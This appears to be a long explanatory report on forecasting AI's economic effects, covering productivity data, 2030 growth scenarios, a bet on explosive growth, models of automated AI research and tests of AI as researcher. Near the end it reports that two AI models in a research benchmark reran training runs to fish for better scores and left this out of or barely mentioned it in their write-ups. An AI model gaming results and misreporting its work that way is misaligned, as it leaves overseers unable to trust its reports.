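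Measured productivity may even fall at first. In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve", in which firms that adopt a major technology first spend heavily on reorganisation that productivity statistics don't count.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a day, and the firm assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Output drops to 95. Statisticians still count all 100 people's labour but do not count the redesign as output, so measured productivity falls 5 percent. If the new process later lets the 100 employees make 115 units, measured productivity rises 21 percent from its low point, although the firm is only 15 percent more productive than when it began.

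The delay can be long. Commercial electric lighting dates from 1879 (San Francisco Fed letter, 2026), but electric motors in individual machines transformed factories only in the 1920s. Humlum and Vestergaard find that Danish employers are already paying for training, oversight and integration, the kind of spending the J-curve requires.

That makes the J-curve a plausible reason for weak TFP growth, but it isn't evidence for a transformative future over a modest one. The dip would look the same whether the reorganisation eventually raised output by 2 percent, raised it by 50 percent, or failed altogether. Forecasters who use the J-curve to explain away disappointing data should also say when they expect the upturn, because otherwise no data could count against their forecast.

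### How far small effects should move a forecast

How much a funder should learn from small effects depends on how probable those effects would be if AI proves transformative, and how probable if it does not. The funder can update the odds of transformation by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second.

Take the foundation that puts the probability of transformative AI at 30 percent, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose that in a modest future there was a 95 percent chance of seeing no clear effect on total employment or TFP by 2026. The result then depends on the same chance in a transformative future:

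| Chance of small effects by 2026 if AI proves transformative | Foundation's new probability of transformation |
|---|---|
| 95% | 30% |
| 85% | 28% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 30% | 12% |

The bottom row applies to forecasts of rapid upheaval. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. This did not happen within the first year. The top rows apply to slower forecasts, such as the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, which diverge only from 2027. So the data so far are fairly strong evidence against forecasts that upheaval would already have started, but very weak evidence against an upheaval in the 2030s.

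The fall in young people's employment might raise the probability of a transformative future again. The fall would have to be about 1.3 times as likely in a transformative future as in a modest one to raise that probability from 28 percent to above one third, where the foundation would switch to Programme A. But even if AI caused the whole fall, an AI that could never do much beyond junior programming and customer service would have caused it too. Settling the dispute over young workers is therefore worth little to this foundation. It is worth much more to a labour ministry, which has to decide whether graduates need a new route into work or only a stronger economy.

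### Indicators that could separate the two futures

The foundation would learn more from measures that would differ between the two futures. Shenk, who wrote the AI Frontiers comparison of forecasts, proposed three such measures in May 2026 and judged that the sceptics were ahead on all of them.

One indicator is the wage gap between occupations. If AI can do only what Acemoglu calls easy tasks, copywriters' pay should fall while nurses' and teachers' pay does not. If AI is moving into hard tasks, pay gaps across occupations should shrink faster than retraining or new licensing rules could explain. Neither has clearly happened. Across 205 US occupations, Davis finds no relationship between exposure to AI and wage growth since 2022. Wages adjust slowly, so a clear answer may take several years. Even then, a widening gap between nurses and copywriters would fit both Acemoglu's future and a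 transformative one, because people whose tasks AI cannot do may get much richer in a transformative future, as in the earlier example of free tasks.

Adoption in regulated sectors could change sooner, perhaps within a year or two. Shenk reports that AI use was below 10 percent in most US sectors, and argues that the trend matters more than the level. A rapid rise in health care would show that regulation and liability are weaker barriers than the sceptics think. But most Danish employers of accountants and legal professionals had adopted chatbots by 2024 without any measurable effect on hours or pay, so it would help to know how many tasks firms hand over completely, as well as how many people use AI. Brookings reports that when businesses connected Claude directly to their own software, 77 percent of the tasks were automated, whereas about half of ordinary chatbot use was to assist a person.

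Research output per dollar matters most for long-run growth. Shenk suggests tracking patents per dollar of research spending, the time from starting a project to filing a patent, and the success rate of clinical trials. If AI can do research, these measures should start to improve as computing power grows, even if the number of scientists stays the same. As of May, patents per researcher showed no obvious upturn and drug approvals had not sped up.

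This is also the slowest of the three indicators, since a drug that AI helped to design in 2026 may not finish its trials until the 2030s. Patent counts may rise sooner if AI makes applications easier to write, even if there are no more inventions. Direct tests of whether AI can do AI research should provide evidence earlier.

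## The Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030

The data so far can't show whether AI's effects will stay small, so some economists compare possible futures instead. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published three scenarios that begin with the AI of mid-2026 and end in very different economies in 2030. Anton Korinek and his four co-authors write that the views are their own. But Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) identifies Korinek and one co-author, Peter McCrory, as Anthropic economists, and one main input is data on how people use Anthropic's Claude.

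A company that sells AI might want AI's effects to look large, to attract investors, or manageable, to reassure regulators, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft, and anyone can change the main assumptions in an online version of the model.

### How the model works

The model divides the economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Each instance of a task goes to whichever is cheaper, a worker or capital (which includes AI systems). The elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5, so tasks that AI cannot do are bottlenecks.

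The scenarios divide workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62 percent of US workers, and AI directly affects tasks only in these jobs. It affects all other workers, such as electricians and cleaners, indirectly. AI can help a cognitive worker do a task or take the task over. The task costs less either way, but when AI takes it over, the whole wage for that task goes to the owners of capital, even if the saving is small.

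Automated work needs computers and data centres, which take time to build. In the model, a 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital increases the capital stock by only 3 percent, and the owners of capital earn a higher return, which reduces workers' gains. In the middle scenario, the average wage ends up 2.1 percent higher than it would have been without AI. It would be 5.6 percent higher if the supply of capital could expand without limit at an unchanged return.

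Pay in cognitive occupations falls too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off. Each year it closes about half of the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed. Most of the new jobs are in the other group of occupations, where a former software developer is at a disadvantage. In normal times, looking for work in the other group is only 17 percent as effective as looking in one's own.

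AI also speeds up research in the model, but only slightly. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is just 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably too low, because their model leaves out most of the feedback from automated research to better AI.

### Inputs and results

Seven inputs define a scenario. The last column below gives the median answers from a survey of US adults on five of these inputs.

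| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Productivity gain on those instances | 35% | 57% | 123% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% | 47% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 | not asked |
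| Effectiveness of job search in the other group | 17% | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Share of staff shortages that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% | not asked |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's work that AI does or helps with, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent depending on the scenario. Acemoglu's formula, almost unchanged, then gives the effect on productivity. In the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent, where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, representing the 57 percent gain.

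| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth over the previous year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
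| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

GDP rises much more than TFP because firms also add capital. In the substantial scenario, they have 14 percent more capital, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the GDP gain. The GDP figures are therefore not comparable with Acemoglu's ten-year forecast of 0.66 percent, which is for TFP. The modest scenario's TFP gain of 0.7 percent is close to his forecast but comes several years sooner.

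Whether the extreme scenario counts as transformative depends on the definition. Its TFP growth of 7.3 percent easily passes the threshold of three to five times the historical average, but its GDP growth of 15.4 percent is only about half the 30 percent often used to define explosive growth. The substantial scenario meets neither threshold, although its 5.4 percent growth would exceed that of the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom.

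In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and nearly the entire increase in GDP goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare cost together. The economy's gain is almost three times those workers' loss, so it would be enough to fund this.

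Compensating workers could be harder in a future with less growth. If AI spreads at the substantial scenario's pace but replaces workers as thoroughly as in the extreme one, and the supply of capital responds only a third as much, GDP rises 7.2 percent but total labour income falls. Compensating cognitive workers would then take 84 percent of the GDP gain. A government that plans for redistribution only in case of explosive growth would be unprepared for this outcome.

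The unemployment figures also depend on how fast cognitive workers' pay falls, and economists do not agree on that speed. If pay adjusted at once, unemployment in the extreme scenario would be 3.1 percent, but cognitive wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay barely adjusted, unemployment would reach 15 percent. The 12 percent in the table is therefore much less certain than the finding that cognitive workers lose out, through lower pay or unemployment.

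### What the public expects

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It then asked about adoption, time saved, automation and finding a new job. Of those surveyed, 52 percent expect AI to be able to run a small online business alone by 2030. For the Nobel-level discovery, 39 percent expect AI to be able to make one by then, and 40 percent say it never will.

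Korinek and colleagues converted each person's answers into inputs and ran the model for the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions, none of which asked for a GDP forecast. The median result is GDP 8.6 percent higher and unemployment of 4.6 percent, very near the substantial scenario. But views vary widely, and the answers from the middle half of respondents imply GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent.

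The match with the substantial scenario is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation uses that scenario's own values for every input the survey did not cover. The conversion also counts each of the eight tasks, from writing emails to winning a Nobel Prize, as about 12 percent of all knowledge work. By this measure, the median cognitive worker expects AI to be capable of 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030, but the same group's median answer for their own jobs was only 27 percent of working hours. Using the 27 percent figure would put the share of tasks AI can affect at about 17 percent of the economy (0.27 × 0.62), below even the modest scenario.

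### Quiet data and missing probabilities

The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, largely because all three start from the same figures for mid-2026. At that point, AI could affect an estimated 14 percent of tasks, and people used it in about 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, so AI did or helped with about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. With the gains that the scenarios assume, that would have raised TFP by only 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total, about as much as a single revision to the annual productivity figures. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) likewise calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large".

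So today's muted data fit every scenario, including the extreme one. They don't make the extreme scenario likely, because a model with an earlier or later take-off could start from the same data.

The share of work done with AI should separate the scenarios fairly soon. In the model, it reaches about 2 percent by the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. A statistical agency that measured this share well, by counting tasks as well as firms that use AI, could warn governments a year or two before the largest effects. That warning would be more useful for programmes that governments can start within months than for those that take five years to build.

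Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so the model alone is not enough to rank priorities. The foundation in the earlier example should choose Programme A only if transformation is more than one-third likely. The model could help the foundation estimate what each programme would yield in each future, but not whether its 30 percent estimate of the chance of transformation is too low. The survey in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the model, doesn't provide that probability either. About 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario, but that doesn't make the scenario 10 percent likely.

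The economists who read the draft disagreed about which scenarios to take seriously. Some told Anthropic that the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others said the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

Policy choices differ greatly between the scenarios. For a moderate acceleration, Anthropic lists more support for displaced workers and possibly taxes on automation. For rapid change, its ideas include sovereign wealth funds that give citizens a stake in AI revenues. A government that has no probabilities for the scenarios can still prefer measures that cost little if they prove unnecessary. For example, it could legislate now for income support that starts only when unemployment among cognitive workers passes 6 percent. The law would cost almost nothing in the modest and substantial scenarios and would already be in place in the extreme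 one.

### The case for 4 to 5 percent growth

Moll and Imas argue that nothing like the extreme scenario will happen in the next 10 to 15 years. They are responding to predictions such as Dario Amodei's of 10 to 15 percent growth a year and Leopold Aschenbrenner's of 30 percent or more. They think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, and they accept that a textbook growth model can produce an economic explosion if machines replace labour. Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth a year is close to what the substantial scenario reaches in 2030, so their dispute is with the extreme scenario rather than the substantial one.

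They recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. A slow start raises the growth required later. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling on schedule would take about 6 percent a year for the next ten.

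The exercise is a good check on careless forecasts, but it is not evidence about AI. People judge how rich they could become from their experience of 2 percent growth, and someone in 1800 would presumably have guessed far too low as well.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas's main argument is that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once, and they doubt that all of them will.

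AI must automate work quickly, but perhaps not throughout the economy. In simulations by the research group Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, although exceeding 30 percent growth takes 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The extreme scenario is similar, with growth of 15 percent when AI has taken over 27 percent of the economy's work. In both cases, speed matters more than breadth. The extreme scenario requires AI's share of work to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years, and critics can reasonably question whether any earlier technology spread that fast.

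People must also keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Otherwise spending shifts to the bottlenecks, which may be physical inputs, services people want from another person, or "messy" jobs. William Blair's *Monthly Macro The Work AI Cannot Reach* gives radiology as an example of a messy job. Radiologists combine reading scans with so many other cognitive and personal tasks that demand for them is at a record high.

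*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement about growth to such bottlenecks. The optimists' best reply is that Epoch AI's simulations include bottlenecks between tasks and still produce rapid growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) conclude that bottlenecks restrain explosive growth. But they also find that the productivity of capital has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of labour and general technology together. Automating a task therefore shifts it to capital, which improves much faster, even if the remaining tasks delay the benefit.

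Somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. Fortune (2026) reports that Imas takes seriously the fear that displaced workers will have no money and the owners of capital will already have all they want, though he thinks an actual fall in GDP is unlikely. The extreme scenario gives some reason to doubt this fear, because total labour income does not fall and the owners of capital fund a 56 percent larger capital stock. But the model assumes that all output finds a buyer, so it cannot test whether demand would be sufficient. On investment, a participant in Asterisk Magazine's *The Great Inflection?* points out that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up. This shows that an economy can expand that fast, though those countries could copy existing technology.

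AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. An optimist could answer that a single attack lowers the level of output once, so only repeated or very large attacks would keep growth out of double digits for a decade. If an attack destroyed 5 percent of output in an economy growing 15 percent a year, growth would fall to about 9 percent that year (1.15 × 0.95 ≈ 1.09) and could return to 15 percent the next. This argument is much less reassuring if attackers improve as fast as the economy grows.

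Finally, AI must automate research and so make technology improve explosively. Trammell and Korinek conclude from the theoretical literature that sufficiently advanced AI is likely to let capital both copy and improve itself. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent with almost no contribution from faster research, which suggests that a short burst of growth may not require automated research. However, the scenario assumes that AI gets much better at each task, which Anthropic says would likely require AI that improves itself.

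Requiring five things at once can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each condition had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. But they are probably not independent, since an AI that could automate research would presumably automate much other work. If one year of double-digit growth requires only four of the conditions, the chance rises to 24 percent even if they are independent.

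More evidence about AI may not settle the disagreement between technologists and economists. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that they differ less in their beliefs about AI than in the beliefs they start from. If so, a funder who pays for better capability tests might find that both sides accept the results but keep their forecasts.

### The bet on 15 percent growth

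Moll has bet money on his view. On 15 and 16 August 2026, he and four others agreed on X to the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest quarterly figure up to one year earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count towards the population, even if official statistics later include AI systems.

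The odds are four to one, in three separate pairs:

| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The amounts rise with consumer prices. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or existential risk. The bet ends as soon as a quarter qualifies in official data, or in early 2034 if none has. In November EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reported larger stakes at the same odds, with Moll's $80,000 against $20,000, and named Dwarkesh Patel and Robin Hanson as further participants, so the bet may have grown.

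At four to one, both sides break even on average if the probability of fast growth is 20 percent. The bet suggests that MacAskill thinks the probability is higher and Moll thinks it is lower, but not by how much. Money is worth less to a winner in a much richer economy, so someone betting on fast growth may need to think its probability is somewhat above 20 percent to find the bet attractive.

The extreme scenario would roughly meet the 15 percent condition by the start of 2030. The bet is therefore close to a wager on whether that scenario arrives within four years of its schedule, and its odds provide the kind of probability estimate that Korinek and colleagues leave out. At a probability of 20 percent, Programme A would yield 2.8 units and the foundation would stay with Programme B. The foundation should not read the odds too literally, though, because AI could transform the economy after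 2033, or without 15 percent growth in any year.

The bet's result will also be a poor test of Moll and Imas's forecast. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely, but Moll would win the bet even if growth reached 12 percent.

### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge many omissions, including catastrophic risks, politics, business cycles and financial crises. They also assume no rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

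In the extreme scenario, output cannot keep growing at 15 percent without robots or much faster research. AI's share of work levels off as it runs out of cognitive tasks, and with an elasticity of 0.5, even free cognitive work can raise output only up to a limit. The scenario therefore describes a very large one-time increase in output over a few years. Whether growth stays high afterwards depends on robots and research, which the model does not cover.

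Some of the scenario's most striking results would also fade in the long run, when workers in the model can move freely between occupations. The gap between cognitive and other wages disappears, and the average wage typically ends up higher than without AI. The shift in income toward owners of capital could last longer. By 2030 they receive 55 percent of income instead of 40 percent, and they could make the change permanent if they used that money to influence elections or tax law. The model does not include politics, so it cannot show whether this would happen.

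The scenarios' results do not account for the risk of human extinction. A funder who ranked the three scenarios by GDP would prefer the extreme one, which would likely require self-improving AI systems. If such systems also brought a 2 percent chance of extinction, every figure in the results table would stay the same.

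## A model of AI that automates AI research

The scenarios to 2030 give automated research only a small effect on growth, because their model leaves out most of the feedback from better AI to faster AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds a model around that feedback. Korinek co-authored both this paper and the scenarios. The idea goes back to 1966, when Irving J. Good, a mathematician, suggested that a machine much cleverer than people could in turn invent machines superior to itself (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*).

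Whether this leads to explosive growth, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, depends on two opposing forces. Better AI can do more research, but discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones.

### Research in a single sector

Economists describe research with an "idea production function", which relates technological progress to the effort that goes into it:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)

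A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI software. R is the research input and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past ideas affect new ones. When φ is below 1, a fixed research effort produces slower and slower growth, so a field has to keep adding researchers to grow at the same rate.

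AI could supply those researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1), so it rises over time if λ + φ is greater than one. The table shows what this means if the first doubling of A takes a year.

| λ + φ | Change in the growth rate with each doubling of A | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
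|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −13% | 20 years |
| 1.0 | none | 10 years |
| 1.2 | +15% | 5.8 years |

If the sum is 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. Economists call this a singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then, but it implies that progress accelerates until something outside the equation slows it down.

Even a sum below one allows a large burst of progress. If AI takes over from human researchers and research input suddenly rises tenfold, then with λ at 0.5, progress is at first about 3.2 times as fast as before, and then begins to slow. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore considers the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the physical limits of efficiency. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that such an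 explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year at about 60 percent. That could matter greatly for safety, even if the acceleration then died out.

### Feedback between sectors

Davidson and colleagues extend the equation to a network of sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. They find that automating research can overcome diminishing returns through a technological feedback loop and an economic one.

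In the technological loop, progress in one field of research speeds up research in others. Suppose that 1 percent more research input eventually improves software by 0.8 percent and chips by 0.5 percent. If AI automates only software research, a 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further 0.8 percent, then 0.64 percent, and the effect dies away. If AI also does all the research on chips, a 1 percent improvement in either technology adds 1 percent to the research input of both. Each round of improvements is then 1.3 times as large as the last (0.8 + 0.5), so growth explodes, although neither sector could have caused this alone.

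With more sectors, economists can put these effects in a matrix, where each entry gives the eventual effect of a 1 percent improvement in one sector on another. Growth explodes if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above one. In the example it is 1.3, so improvements grow by a factor of 1.3 each round.

In the economic loop, better AI raises output, and part of that output pays for more research. If a 1 percent improvement in software also brings in enough revenue to buy another 0.3 percent of research input, software alone passes the threshold, because 0.8 × 1.3 is 1.04. This loop is probably slower, since companies have to sell the better AI and build data centres before the revenue can increase research.

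In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to trends in AI progress, a singularity occurs within six years after AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. The forecast is conditional on software research being automated and does not estimate whether or when that will happen. The 5 percent matters because automating research alone might not transform the economy, as Trammell and Korinek conclude from the literature.

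GATE, the model behind the Epoch AI simulations in the previous section, represents the economic loop in more detail. In GATE, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Its developers later advised only moderate confidence in results such as its growth of more than 20 percent a year. That seems right, because nobody has measured how much computing power it takes to automate a given share of the economy, and governments might restrict AI or customers might prefer human work even where machines are cheaper.

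### How far bottlenecks slow the explosion

Jones and Tonetti also let AI automate both production and research, but find a much slower acceleration. They assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of only 0.3, which makes the bottlenecks severe.

They illustrate the severity by supposing that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is those tasks' share of GDP and σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. If AI did cognitive work worth a third of GDP, output would rise 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75.

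These gains are smaller than those in the earlier table of free tasks because displaced workers do not move to the bottlenecks. The software example also provides little evidence about automated AI research, because its 2 percent covers only what software does today, whereas Davidson and colleagues consider software that learns to do other tasks.

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, more tasks become automated over time. In one version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in US private business since 1950, and in the other they improve as fast as computers. The results below are from the March 2026 draft, which describes its numbers as preliminary.

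| | Like private business | Like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Yearly fall in the share of tasks people do, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060 |
| Strength of feedback (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

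The last row is equivalent to the eigenvalue in Davidson and colleagues' network, and growth explodes if it exceeds one. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and φ at −2, following a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of research across the economy. λ and φ then add up to −1, far below one. But in the slower version, 1 percent more ideas makes machines about 4 percent more productive, which almost makes up for the low sum. The exponents are therefore hard to interpret unless the model also specifies how ideas affect productivity.

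A feedback strength (Φ) of 0.95 is very close to the threshold of one. Φ also depends on capital's long-run share of income, which the draft puts at about 36 percent. A share of 38 percent would push Φ above one, so even the cautious version does not rule out an explosion, though the approach to it would still be slow. The cautious version leads to growth of 19 percent a year in the very long run.

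The historical evidence is weaker than the precise figures make it look. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, their minimum estimate of machines' advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Both papers therefore allow for an explosion and disagree mainly about speed. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. In the extreme scenario for 2030, people's share of the economy's work shrinks by roughly 9 percent a year, more than twice the rate in Jones and Tonetti's computer version. No industry in their data has automated that fast, which is a good reason for doubt. But an AI that can learn many kinds of office work at once would not have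 to spread one industry at a time, as earlier machines did.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth in the very long run depends on whether some tasks will always need people. If 3 percent of tasks do, growth eventually falls to a low rate set by how fast people improve at those tasks. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. In the slower version of the model, the two paths look the same for 75 years, so a funder watching GDP during that time could not tell which one the economy is on.

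### The returns to AI research

The returns to AI research are easiest to estimate when a field grows steadily, because the ratio λ/(1 − φ) then equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input. If φ is below 1, this ratio exceeds one exactly when λ + φ does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise expresses its condition for an explosion as ratios of observable growth rates.

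It is difficult to decide what counts as research input. Suppose that software efficiency doubles every year, the number of researchers doubles every 18 months, and the computing power they use for experiments doubles every six months. The same history then gives a ratio of 1.5 if input is measured by the number of researchers, in which case automated research would lead to explosive progress, but 0.5 if it is measured by computing power, in which case progress would fade.

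An explosion would also differ greatly from steady growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research outside steady growth among the things economists still have to measure. If a laboratory's research staff grew a thousandfold in a year, the newcomers might duplicate far more work than researchers did when the field grew gradually. The paper also leaves research taste, the ability to choose promising problems, to future work.

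The simplest models leave out research taste, the ability to choose good problems, because they treat a more efficient AI as a larger number of identical researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind OpenAI's early language models. The paper separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). If AI cannot choose good problems, human judgement remains the bottleneck. Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

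### Whether scarce computing power is a bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and this takes chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that limited computing power or data could slow software progress even if AI did all the thinking.

When Jones and Tonetti's formula is applied to research, the result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. Suppose each accounts for half the cost of AI research, and AI provides unlimited researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, total research input can at most double. At 0.75 it can rise eightfold, and at one or above there is no limit. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a λ of 0.5, unlimited researchers would speed up progress by only 41 percent.

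Better software may also ease the shortage of chips. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, a laboratory can run twice as many training experiments on the same chips. This helps most when small experiments predict what will work in large models. It helps much less if researchers have to test ideas on the largest models and those models keep growing.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated the figure. This suggests that AI can improve quickly without ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding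 a better algorithm may take many experiments, even if training the final model with it takes little computing power. Past algorithmic progress doesn't show how fast progress would have been with ten times the researchers and the same chips.

Development time could also be a bottleneck. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that once research moves very fast, the length of the development cycle limits further acceleration. If training and checking a new model takes three months, there can be only four generations of models a year, even if new ideas arrive instantly. The paper also finds that improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying when no single company is. An estimate from one laboratory could therefore understate the feedback across the field.

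### Tests of AI as a researcher

AI systems were still poor at original AI research in the autumn of 2026, though they already did much of the engineering. Epoch AI tested whether they could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent (Owen, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

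Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own mistakes, and neither model had seen it. In a summary of the report, Owen and Bye (2026) write that Sol would have scored 35 percent on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower and seems to have been copied from older techniques. They count Fable 5's attempt as no improvement.

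Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. A company that used such models as researchers would have to check all their results, which would take some of the human time that automation should save.

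The newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in training, but they still did not fully match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. But the benchmark is demanding because it compares one attempt by each model with a human project that succeeded well enough to publish, and many human projects fail. A fairer test would also give human researchers the same task and computing time.

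Other tests found similar weaknesses. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and responded to reviewers' criticism by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked agents to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Anthropic's Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but none of the agents found a fundamentally new method.

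Yet AI already seems to be speeding up research at one leading company. The independent evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the figure falls to 1.4 times when the data include other developers' models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

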